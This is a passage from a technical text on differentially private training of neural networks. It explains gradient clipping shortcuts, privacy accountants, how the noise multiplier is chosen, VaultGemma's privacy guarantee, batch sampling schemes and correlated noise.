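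Software can clip each record's gradient without building it. In a layer that multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one record is the product of two vectors, the input and the error signal that comes back through the network, so its length is the product of their lengths. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software can compute the length from 2,000 numbers instead of the gradient's million entries. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) credits the idea to Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the original DP-SGD paper. The software then multiplies each record's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖) and computes the gradient of the total loss, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients. This requires a second backward pass through the network.

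The shortcut is harder to use for text, because a sequence's gradient is the sum of one such product per token. One common method, ghost clipping, computes the gradient's length from two tables that compare every token with every other. Another, fast gradient clipping, builds each record's gradient one layer at a time. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the tables hold about two million numbers, compared with 17 million for the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. At 100,000 tokens, they hold 20 billion numbers, or 80 GB per sequence.

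In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a gradient's length from about 32 random projections. This saved up to 40% of the memory on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. If the estimate is too low, the gradient can still be longer than C after clipping, so they had to extend the privacy analysis. The noise multipliers they needed were close to those for exact clipping.

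These shortcuts usually assume that a gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. This fails when two parts of a model share weights, as when a language model uses the same embedding table for input and output tokens.

McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, measured how much differentially private training slows models of up to 100 million parameters on a single consumer graphics card. With their own library, training ran at 41% to 50% of ordinary speed for image networks and 62% to 75% for transformers, the usual design for language models. With Opacus, another library, training was more than ten times slower than ordinary training in the worst case. JAX-Privacy's developers ran this comparison themselves with default settings, so it may not show the fastest speed Opacus can reach.

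### Other demands on the software

The bound of C holds only if each record's gradient depends on that record alone. Batch normalisation violates this condition because it rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the whole batch. Removing one of four records would then change the gradients of the other three, and the clipped sum could change by up to 7C. Ertan and van Dijk exclude such layers and suggest group normalisation, which takes its averages within one record. A loss that compares records causes the same problem.

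When a batch doesn't fit into memory, the software can use accumulation, which means clipping and summing gradients one partial batch at a time and updating the weights only at the end. It can add the noise once, to the full sum, as Google DeepMind's tutorial does with 64 partial batches of 16 records. It can also add a share of the noise to each partial sum, as Google did for VaultGemma. The variances of the shares add up, so with 64 partial sums each share needs a standard deviation of σC/8. Adding the full noise to every partial sum would still protect privacy, but the total noise would be eight times stronger than needed.

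If the random draw selects no records, the software must still add noise and update the weights, since skipping the update would reveal that the batch was empty. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that Opacus has used three different divisors over its history, and that the choice affects the privacy guarantee.

Momentum and Adam are two common ways of turning gradients into updates. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients, and Adam also scales each coordinate by its typical recent size. Neither causes extra privacy loss if it uses only the noisy gradients, because it is then processing an output that is already private. For the same reason, *Curvature-Aware Clipping* can adapt the shape of its clipping region to earlier noisy gradients. This reasoning fails if the optimiser also uses raw data. For example, lowering the learning rate when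 the exact training loss stops improving makes the weights depend on the records in a way that the noise does not cover.

The main libraries for clipping gradients and adding noise are Google's TensorFlow Privacy, Meta's Opacus for PyTorch, and Google DeepMind's JAX-Privacy, which Google used to train VaultGemma. McKenna and colleagues advise against writing these steps from scratch because the worst mistakes are hard to notice. Most programming errors make a model train badly, but an error that weakens the clipping or the noise usually makes it train better.

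## Finding the noise multiplier and stating the guarantee

Once a trainer has chosen a target ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, they still need to find the noise multiplier σ. No exact formula gives σ from ε for a run with random batches, so the trainer picks a trial σ, uses an accountant to compute the resulting ε, and adjusts σ until ε meets the target. Some accountants bound ε much more tightly than others, so the same target can lead to very different amounts of noise.

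### Adding up the steps

Each step has its own privacy loss, the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The ratios of successive steps multiply, so the losses add. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, build their accountant on this fact. The total loss Y of a run is the sum of T random numbers, and its distribution determines every (ε, δ) pair that the run satisfies:

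δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Y))],

where the average is over runs that include the record. The formula weights each loss above ε by the size of the overshoot.

Simple addition charges every step its worst loss. In a real run some steps suggest that the record was present and others suggest that it was absent, so much of the evidence cancels. The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, takes account of part of this. It states that k releases, each (ε, δ)-private, are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private with

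ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the advanced composition theorem gives ε′ ≈ 5.9, compared with 10 from simple addition. At ε = 1 it gives about 220, which is worse than the 100 from simple addition. The theorem improves on simple addition only when each release has a small ε, and its bound doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution.

These totals all assume an attacker who sees every intermediate model, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points out. Most trainers publish only the final weights, so the true leakage may be smaller. Some analyses cover an attacker who sees only the final weights, and their bounds can stop growing as training gets longer. But these analyses rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss, that neural networks do not meet.

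### Why random batches help

Xia, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain the benefit of random batches using the example of an attacker who wants to know whether John's data was in the dataset. Even if it was, the random draw may have left John out of the batch, so the attacker learns less from what they see.

Abadi and colleagues illustrated their accountant with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so each record enters about 100 batches. If the attacker knew which ones, the rule for adding squares would give μ = √100/4 = 2.5 and ε of about 13. With the same noise and the same number of uses of the record, keeping the draws secret lowers μ to about 0.25 and ε to below 1.

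To calculate this, let x be the noisy sum measured along the record's gradient, after the attacker has subtracted the other records and divided by σC. Without the record, x follows a standard normal distribution. With it, x follows the same distribution with probability 1 − q, and a normal distribution centred on 1/σ with probability q. The ratio of the two probabilities is

R(x) = 1 − q + q·exp(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)),

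and the privacy loss of the step is ln R(x). Suppose x = 4, which noise alone exceeds about once in 30,000 steps. If the record were certain to be in the batch, the loss would be 0.97. With q = 0.01 it is 0.016. In the other direction, R(x) never falls below 1 − q, so no single step can provide strong evidence that the record was absent.

For a general mechanism, a step that is (ε, δ)-private on a random batch is roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the whole dataset when ε is small. This rule is useful for rough estimates, but accountants for DP-SGD use the exact ratio R(x). That ratio assumes the software draws each record independently and afresh at every step, so other ways of forming batches need a different calculation.

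### From the moments accountant to Rényi divergence

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant to add up the privacy loss of DP-SGD. It calculates the average of a power of R(x) at each step, rather than following the full distribution of the loss. These averages multiply from step to step, and Markov's inequality then limits how often the total loss can exceed ε. In the example above, the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method, a strong composition theorem of the kind already described, gave 9.34.

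Ilya Mironov generalised the method in 2017 as Rényi differential privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α = ln E[R^α] / (α − 1),

where the average is over runs without the record. For DP-SGD with independently drawn records and a whole number α, the average for one step is a finite sum:

E[R^α] = Σ C(α, k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to α,

where C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The divergences of successive steps add, so a run of T identical steps has a total of T·D_α. Calculating it takes no longer for a million steps than for one.

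The last task is to convert the total into ε. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, uses a closed formula published in 2020:

ε = T·D_α + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

Every α gives a valid ε, so the accountant computes ε for many values of α and keeps the smallest. Bok proved that ε has a single minimum as α varies, which makes the search quick. In the running example, the best whole-number value is α = 17. At that α, the divergence over 10,000 steps adds up to 0.554, and the formula gives 0.554 − 0.061 + 0.543 ≈ 1.04. The improvement over 1.26 comes almost entirely from the better conversion.

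Even the best conversion gives a somewhat loose ε, because a moment summarises the distribution of the privacy loss in one number. Many distributions share that number, and the converted ε has to hold for the worst of them.

### Calculating the whole distribution

Numerical accountants avoid the conversion by computing the distribution of the total loss, called the privacy loss distribution. The distribution of a sum of independent terms is the convolution of their distributions. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, computed this convolution with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which turns convolution into multiplication. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) extended the method to runs whose steps differ, for example because the noise changes during training.

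The software divides the possible losses of one step into narrow bins and computes each bin's probability from q and σ. It cuts off the extreme tails and tracks the resulting error. It then convolves the distribution with itself T times and uses the formula for Y to compute δ for any ε.

Rounding is the main difficulty, since tiny errors in each step could add up over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the binned distribution so that its mean equals the true mean. The rounding errors then partly cancel, and the total error over T steps grows with √T instead of T. This allows wider bins, so computing time also grows only with about √T. An earlier FFT accountant became unstable beyond 2,000 steps in one of their tests, while typical training runs have between 1,000 and 300,000 steps.

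Their software returns upper and lower bounds on the true curve that nearly coincide. Because its arithmetic has limited precision, it accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰. That is enough for most datasets, but VaultGemma's δ is barely above the limit.

The table shows how much each refinement changes ε in the running example. The last two rows use the exact condition for Gaussian noise, and the fourth row adds a small correction for the uneven shape of the loss.

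| Method (q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁵) | ε |
|---|---|
| Strong composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Rényi divergence with the 2020 conversion | 1.04 |
| Full privacy loss distribution | about 0.95 |
| Limit formula (see below) | 0.94 |

The drop from 1.04 to 0.95 looks small, but it comes from a tighter analysis and doesn't weaken privacy. Gopi and colleagues note that lowering ε from 2 to 1 this way can allow four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

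Numerical accountants are now standard. Ullah and colleagues list several tools in use, including the accountant by Gopi and colleagues, the FFT accountants, and the libraries Opacus and dp-accounting. Sarwate and colleagues describe a saddle-point accountant, which reweights the privacy loss distribution towards the region that matters for δ and then approximates it with a normal curve. Gomez and colleagues treat the results of numerical accountants as exact for practical purposes, because attackers who can choose the entire training dataset come close to the computed limits.

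Bok found an exception to this ranking when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record. A numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that is at least as bad as the real algorithm for every ε at once, and in this setting it has to combine two different worst cases to get one. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order α at a time, so it can choose that case more precisely. In Bok's calculations, the Rényi bound became the tighter of the two as the number of steps grew, while the numerical bound was often better for short runs. Both bounds are valid, so a trainer in this setting can calculate both and report the smaller ε.

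### The search

The trainer fixes δ, q and T, and looks for the smallest σ whose ε does not exceed the target. More noise always lowers ε, so the software can use binary search, as it does to find s for a single Gaussian release. Here it checks each candidate σ with an accountant instead of the exact condition.

Suppose the target in the running example is ε = 2. At σ = 4 the accountant gives an ε of about 0.95, so less noise would be enough. At σ = 2 it gives about 2.2, slightly above the target. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values of σ leads to about 2.13. The trainer rounds the result up, since rounding down breaks the guarantee. VaultGemma's noise multiplier, 0.6143481, is evidently the output of such a search.

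Each trial value requires a complete run of the accountant, so a slow accountant slows the search. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) studies a variant of DP-SGD in which users send compressed gradients. Its method cut the search from several hours to at most a few minutes for 600,000 users and a target of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The search is already fast for ordinary DP-SGD.

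*Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that the ratio σ/q approaches a constant as the number of steps grows, so for long runs, halving the sampling rate q roughly halves the noise multiplier σ needed. This pattern breaks down when σ gets close to 1. In the example with ε = 2, halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers σ from 2.13 to about 1.2, which is more than half.

### The limit formula

A formula for μ gives a good first guess for σ and shows how the settings interact. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived it from a central limit theorem. If a run consists of many steps that each leak very little, the total loss is nearly normal, and the whole run is about as private as a single Gaussian release with

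μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula follows from the ratio R(x), which has mean 1 and variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) when the record is absent. When R stays close to 1, the loss ln R is close to R − 1 and has almost the same variance. The variances add over T steps, so the total is about Tq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). The loss of a Gaussian release has variance μ², and equating the two gives μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ is about q√T/σ.

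Solving for σ gives

σ ≈ 1/√(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T))).

For the target ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is 0.50 and the formula gives σ ≈ 2.11, within 1% of the accountant's value. In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) found almost the same expression for a scheme that puts each record into exactly one random batch per pass over the data.

However, Gopi and colleagues tested the formula with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and found that it can greatly understate the true ε, while the Rényi accountant overstated it. Understating ε is the more serious error because the training is then less private than claimed, whereas overstating it leads to unnecessary noise and lower accuracy. Two published training runs show when the formula is reliable.

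The image classifier that Gomez and colleagues examined had 50,000 training images, an expected batch of 16,384, σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps. This makes q ≈ 0.328, and the formula gives μ ≈ 1.56. The numerical accountant gives 1.57, which corresponds to ε ≈ 7.45 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The run was originally reported with ε = 8. The Rényi conversion gives almost exactly 8 for these settings, so the difference probably comes from an older accountant. The formula works well here because each step contains so much noise that a record in the batch shifts the result by only 1/9.4 of a standard deviation.

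The formula greatly underestimates ε for VaultGemma. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 out of an estimated 12.7 billion sequences, so q ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. With these values, the formula gives μ ≈ 0.047, or ε ≈ 0.26 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google reported ε = 2.0 at that δ, using the numerical accountant in its own library.

### Why VaultGemma's epsilon is so much larger

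The difference comes from very rare steps. A given sequence enters only about four of the 100,000 batches, but the noise in each batch is weak. When a batch contains the sequence, its gradient shifts the result by 1.6 standard deviations. This normally reveals little, because the attacker has no reason to believe that a particular batch contained the sequence. But if the noise also happens to point strongly in the direction of the sequence's gradient, the result would be so improbable without the sequence that this evidence outweighs the low chance that the batch contained it.

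The ratio R(x) shows that a single step can push the loss above 1.7 only if the batch includes the sequence and the noise exceeds 6.3 standard deviations in the right direction. The probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ each time the sequence is in a batch, and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the four or so times it is included during the run. Weighted by how far the loss exceeds 1.7, these events contribute about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to δ, which is Google's entire δ. The true ε therefore has to be about 1.7 even if every other step leaks nothing.

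The limit formula misses such events because it treats the total loss as a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.047. A loss of 1.7 is then 36 standard deviations out and practically never happens. A larger δ would make the error much smaller, because the guarantee could exclude the rarest steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula would give ε ≈ 0.15, and the true value would be less than twice that.

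The remaining gap between 1.7 and 2.0 is probably due to the number of sequences, which is not in Google's report. With just under 10 billion sequences, q would be higher and the same calculation would give 2.0.

The limit formula is therefore useful for planning, especially with σ well above 1 and a moderate δ, but a published guarantee needs an accountant that returns an upper bound.

### Reporting more than one pair

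An accountant computes the whole curve, but most publications reduce it to one (ε, δ) pair. Besides the limit of e^ε·α + δ on the share of members that a test can catch, a pair implies a second one, which is tighter when ε is large:

1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α).

For the image classifier, with ε = 7.45 and α = 10%, the first limit is far above 1. The second is 99.95%, much higher than the 61% from the full curve.

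Gomez and colleagues argue that a guarantee should be short and describe common algorithms accurately, and that a smaller number should always mean more privacy. When publications each report a single (ε, δ) pair with different values of δ, a smaller ε doesn't necessarily mean more privacy. The table gives some of their conversions to μ.

| ε | μ at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ at δ = 10⁻⁶ | μ at δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
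| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |

A guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one of ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because the first corresponds to μ = 1.26 and the second to μ = 1.31. Since δ usually depends on the size of the dataset, comparing ε alone is likely to mislead when models were trained on different data.

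Gomez and colleagues measure the accuracy of a reported guarantee by its regret, the largest amount by which it understates the best attacker's error rate, over all the beliefs the attacker might start with. For the image classifier, the regret was 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair and 0.1% for μ. Even the complete set of Rényi divergences had a regret of 20.8%.

Their procedure for finding μ does not use the limit formula. The accountant produces a trade-off curve with a finite number of corner points, each with a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. For each corner, the software calculates

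Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

and the largest result is μ. This is the smallest μ whose curve lies nowhere above the true one, so it never overstates the protection. The calculation takes a fraction of a second once the curve is available.

The same method gave μ = 2.70 for the 2020 US census. At that value, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could identify at most 65% of members, a slightly tighter limit than the 70% that Terada and colleagues derived. The analysis took seconds on a laptop, while an earlier one took more than nine hours on 96 processors.

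Reported values of μ need checking too. The same paper's summary table mistakenly lists μ = 1.3 for the image classifier, which would mean ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The text gives μ = 1.57, which agrees with both the limit formula and the 61% detection limit.

### Where μ fits badly

As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a regret below 1% for any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ is far below 2. A Gaussian curve that covers its reported pair needs μ of about 0.3, at least six times the 0.047 that describes its ordinary steps. Because reporting 0.3 would exaggerate what most membership tests could achieve and reporting 0.047 would leave out the rare steps that leak the most, it is better to report the full curve for runs like this one.

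The Gaussian curve is also a poor match for methods that do not use Gaussian noise. In randomised response, a survey technique, each person gives a true answer with a known probability and a false one otherwise. Its trade-off curve consists of straight lines, and describing it by μ has a regret of 5.8%. An algorithm known only to satisfy one (ε, δ) pair may have no finite μ. One example is the algorithm that occasionally publishes a record in full, because a test that looks for the published record identifies some members with no false alarms. In such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the curve, alongside the usual ε at a fixed δ.

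Whatever summary a trainer chooses, publishing σ, q, T, δ and the neighbour rule lets readers repeat the calculation and update ε when a better accountant appears. One such update lowered the image classifier's ε from 8 to 7.45. Google published VaultGemma's σ, T and batch size but not the number of sequences, so outsiders can only estimate q.

### Calibrating to attack risk

The search for σ can target an attack's success instead of ε. In 2024 Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed attack-aware calibration, in which the trainer sets a limit on that success and searches for the smallest σ that keeps it below the limit. The accountant already computes the trade-off curve, so only the quantity checked during the search changes.

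Suppose we require that a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catch at most 5% of members. For a Gaussian curve, this means μ = Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 0.68. With q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the limit formula gives σ ≈ 1.6. If we calibrate to a single (ε, δ) pair instead, e^ε × 0.01 + δ must be at most 0.05, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ we need ε ≈ 1.61 and σ ≈ 2.5. This is over 50% more noise for the same stated protection, because a single pair doesn't describe the rest of the curve.

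In exchange, the published ε is higher. The run with σ = 1.6 has ε of about 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. It is less private than the other run because it adds less noise, but it meets the limit that the trainer set.

An attacker's advantage over blind guessing also depends on the false-alarm rate. At the same μ of 0.68, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate can catch 0.8% of members, which is eight times as many as blind guessing, compared with five times at 1%. An attacker who wants to be certain about a few people will use a low false-alarm rate, so a hospital, for example, should set its limit there. A limit on average accuracy at even odds would be a poor substitute, because an attack can have low average accuracy and still identify a few patients with near certainty.

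## Matching the calculation to how batches are drawn and averaged

A privacy accountant computes ε for the algorithm its formulas describe, which may differ from the one the training code runs. Most accountants assume that each record joins each batch independently of the others, but most code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches. The formulas also leave out the division that turns a noisy sum into an average, which is safe only if the divisor does not depend on the private data. Either mismatch can make the published ε false, even if the trainer uses exactly the σ that the accountant returned.

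### Shuffled batches

Researchers call the independent draw Poisson sampling. Its batch size changes at every step, while compilers and Google's TPU chips need arrays of fixed shape. Picking random records from a dataset that does not fit into memory is also slow. Ordinary code therefore shuffles the data for each epoch (one pass over the dataset) and takes the records in order. Abadi and colleagues described this shortcut in 2016 and assumed independent draws only "for ease of analysis". *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that state-of-the-art implementations often shuffle but report ε as though they had used Poisson sampling.

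Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much the shortcut understates ε for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.994 under shuffling. Taking the records in a fixed order would give ε = 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection at this noise level. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

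Their proof uses a worst-case dataset in which the target's clipped gradient points one way and everyone else's points the opposite way, all with length C. The zero-out rule replaces the absent target with a blank record. In units of C, a shuffled batch of b records then sums to −b if it contains neither the target nor the blank, −b + 2 if it contains the target, and −b + 1 if it contains the blank. One batch therefore differs from the rest whether or not the target was in the data. An attacker who can identify that batch only has to decide whether its sum exceeds −b by 2 or by 1, which is as easy as it would be without shuffling.

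Under Poisson sampling, the blank has no effect on the batch sums, because the other records join each batch regardless of it. The attacker has to consider that a high sum in one of 10,000 steps may be only noise. The formula for R(x) from the previous section shows how much this weakens the attacker's evidence. At ε = 10.997 in a fixed order, the probability ratio is about 59,700. With q = 1/10,000, it drops to about 1 + 59,700/10,000 ≈ 7, and its logarithm is 1.94, almost exactly the ε that the accountant gives. Under shuffling, the factor of 1/10,000 appears in the probabilities with and without the record, so it cancels.

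The figures for shuffling are lower bounds, so the true ε may be higher. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that the known upper bounds are often no better than the guarantee for a fixed order. The fixed-order guarantee holds for any shuffled run, because shuffling never weakens it. After E epochs, it equals the guarantee of a single Gaussian release with μ = √E/σ. For 10 epochs at σ = 1, this gives ε of about 18 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Someone who has already trained on shuffled data can safely report the ε calculated this way, though it will usually be a weak guarantee.

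Chua and colleagues also compared models trained with Poisson and shuffled batches to predict clicks on 46 million advertising records, with expected batch sizes from 1,024 to 262,144. At equal σ, the two methods gave similar accuracy. When the researchers raised σ for the shuffled runs to cover the leakage they could prove, shuffling gave worse models at small ε, even though this σ was still an optimistic estimate of the noise needed. At large ε, shuffling did slightly better because Poisson sampling can put a record into several batches of the same epoch, which requires more noise.

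Poisson sampling leaves about 37% of the records unused after one epoch's worth of steps and about 0.7% after five epochs. Without noise, this made the Poisson models less accurate than the shuffled ones, but the effect disappeared in private training.

Many data loaders shuffle only partially. They fill a buffer, return a random record from it and replace that record with the next one in the file, so a record near the end of the file cannot appear early. Neither the Poisson calculation nor the results for full shuffles cover this kind of sampling.

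### Truncated Poisson batches

*Scalable DP-SGD* also shows how to run Poisson sampling on hardware that needs fixed shapes. The trainer chooses a maximum batch size, and the software draws a Poisson batch at each step. It drops random records from a batch that exceeds the maximum and fills the empty slots in a smaller one with blank records that have zero weight.

Dropping records changes the algorithm, and the analysis adds the difference to δ. Let Ψ be the probability that one Poisson batch exceeds the maximum. A truncated run is identical to an untruncated one unless some batch overflows, which happens with probability at most TΨ. Truncation can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most TΨ. This applies to both datasets in the definition of differential privacy, and the factor e^ε multiplies one of the two changes, so the total becomes

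δ + T(1 + e^ε)Ψ.

Google drew VaultGemma's batches this way. The expected batch was 517,989 sequences, and the chips had room for 524,288. The batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, so the maximum is 8.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of overflow is about 10⁻¹⁸ per step. Over 100,000 steps at ε = 2, truncation adds about 10⁻¹² to δ, or 1% of the stated value. *VaultGemma* reports that padding was less than 2% of the batch and that drawing the batches during training caused no significant slowdown.

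Small batches need relatively more padding because the standard deviation of the batch size grows only with the square root of the expected size. With an expected batch of 1,000, a margin of nine standard deviations would leave more than a fifth of the slots blank. A smaller margin makes overflows more common. When a batch overflows, the software truncates it, so removing one record makes room for another that would have been dropped, and the sum can change by 2C instead of C. A 2025 analysis by Ganesh applies the doubled sensitivity only to the cases in which the batch overflows.

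*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) avoids the doubling by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before truncating it. For a fixed total count, removing a real record then amounts to replacing it with a blank, so the two batches differ in one slot and their sums differ by at most C.

The blanks also hide the true batch size. Poisson accounting assumes that nobody sees it, but a server that collects gradients from phones can count the messages. Adding noise to the counts and accounting for their privacy loss separately would not be enough, because the counts and the gradient sums depend on the same secret draw. In calculations by Feldman and colleagues, the extra privacy loss was below 1% once the expected number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 32 for a batch of 1,000.

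### One random step per epoch

Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, assigns each record independently and at random to one of the M steps of an epoch. Every record is in exactly one batch per epoch, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is about as easy to implement as shuffling and gives similar accuracy at the same σ. In practical settings, its privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. A blank record does not make its batch identifiable here, because the other records are assigned independently of it.

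Ertan and van Dijk derive a bound for this scheme that needs no accountant. Suppose an attacker knows all other records, sees every noisy sum and starts at even odds about the target. As in the previous section, each noisy sum reduces to one number, which leaves M numbers per epoch. Without the target, all of them are standard normal. With it, one of them, at a random step, has mean 1/σ instead of 0. If x_j is the number from step j, the ratio of the two probabilities is

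L = (Y₁ + … + Y_M)/M, where Y_j = exp(x_j/σ − 1/(2σ²)).

When the target is absent, each Y_j has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Their average L also has mean 1, and since the steps are independent, its variance is M times smaller. The mean of L² is therefore 1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M. Each epoch uses a fresh allocation, so the ratios of the epochs multiply, and so do the means of their squares. After E epochs the total ratio has mean 1 and variance

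c = (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1.

The best possible guess is right with probability ½ plus a quarter of the ratio's average distance from 1. That average distance cannot exceed the standard deviation √c, which gives

attack accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

For M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1, the fraction (e − 1)/100 is 0.0172. Raising 1.0172 to the tenth power gives 1.186, so c = 0.186 and √c = 0.431, and the attack accuracy is at most 60.8%. For the same settings, the limit formula from the previous section gives μ ≈ 0.41, or an accuracy of about 58%, but that is an approximation rather than a guaranteed bound.

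A trainer can also solve the bound for σ. If the accuracy may be at most ½ + λ/2, with λ no larger than ½, then

σ = 1/√(ln(1 + M((1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1))).

A maximum accuracy of 55% means λ = 0.1, and with M = 100 and E = 10 this gives σ ≈ 1.74.

The formula overestimates the noise needed because it uses only the variance of the ratio. Ertan and van Dijk computed the best attack's accuracy exactly, by numerical integration. At σ = 1.74, that accuracy is 53.9%, not 55%. For nine combinations of 100 to 500 steps and 10 to 40 epochs, the formula gave 15% to 25% more noise than the exact calculation. Using the exact σ raised the average accuracy of their four trained models by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. A computer finds the exact σ in about ten seconds and verifies it within minutes, so the formula is most useful for planning.

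The formula is uninformative when there is little noise. At σ = 0.5, with the same M and E, it gives 262%. For c above 1, a sharper version, ½ + ½·c/(1 + c), gives 99.3% in this case. The bound also covers only average accuracy at even odds, so a trainer who needs a limit at a low false-alarm rate, or an (ε, δ) pair, still has to run an accountant for random allocation.

Random allocation also cannot make very weak noise private. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that strong privacy in a shuffled epoch requires σ to be at least 1/√(2 ln M), and the same limit applies to random allocation.

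### Noise that cancels over time

Random sampling is sometimes impractical. In federated learning, for example, phones compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server, which cannot easily choose participants at random or hide who took part. Feldman and colleagues note that this difficulty led to methods that don't need sampling. One is DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Peter Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021. It correlates the noise across steps so that later steps cancel part of the noise from earlier ones.

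Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate moves the weights in proportion to the sum of the noisy gradients, so accuracy depends mainly on the total noise in that sum. If the noise is independent across steps, the total after t steps has √t times the standard deviation of one step's noise. Suppose each step instead adds a fresh random draw and subtracts half of the previous step's draw. If the fresh draws are 2, −1, 1 and 2, the noise added is 2, −2, 1.5 and 1.5, which sums to 3, while the fresh draws sum to 4. In general, the total includes all of the latest draw but only half of each earlier one.

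The cancellation weakens privacy, because an attacker can partly undo it. Adding half of the first noisy sum to the second leaves only one fresh draw of noise in the second, and the attacker can continue in the same way through the whole run. But a record that entered at step 1 with a gradient of length C now also appears at step 2 with length C/2, at step 3 with length C/4, and so on. The squares of μ add, so the total is

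μ = (1/σ)·√(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.155/σ.

The fresh draws therefore have to be 15.5% larger to give the same privacy as independent noise, or 2.29 times as large if each step cancels 90% of the previous draw. The table shows the noise in the running total, in units of C, when each record is used once and μ = 1.

| Share of the previous draw cancelled | After 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
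|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 5.9 | 18 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.6 |

Correlated noise can give a less noisy final total than Poisson sampling at the same ε. In the one-epoch example with 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling with σ = 0.5 gives ε just under 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and the noise in the final total is 50C. If each step instead cancels 99% of the previous draw, the same ε requires fresh draws of about 16C, but the noise in the final total is 22C. The privacy guarantee then holds for any order of the records. For roughly the first 1,100 steps, the running total is noisier with correlated noise than with Poisson sampling.

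With many epochs and strong noise, independent noise with sampling can leave less noise in the final total than correlated noise does. In the running example of the previous section (q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000), independent noise with Poisson batches leaves a standard deviation of 400C. If each record instead returns every 100 steps and each step cancels a fixed share of the previous step's noise draw, the best share is about 98%, which leaves about 510C at the same μ. The effects of a record's repeated uses overlap and add up, so correlated noise also needs a limit on how often a record appears and a minimum gap between its uses. A phone can enforce both by recording when it last took part.

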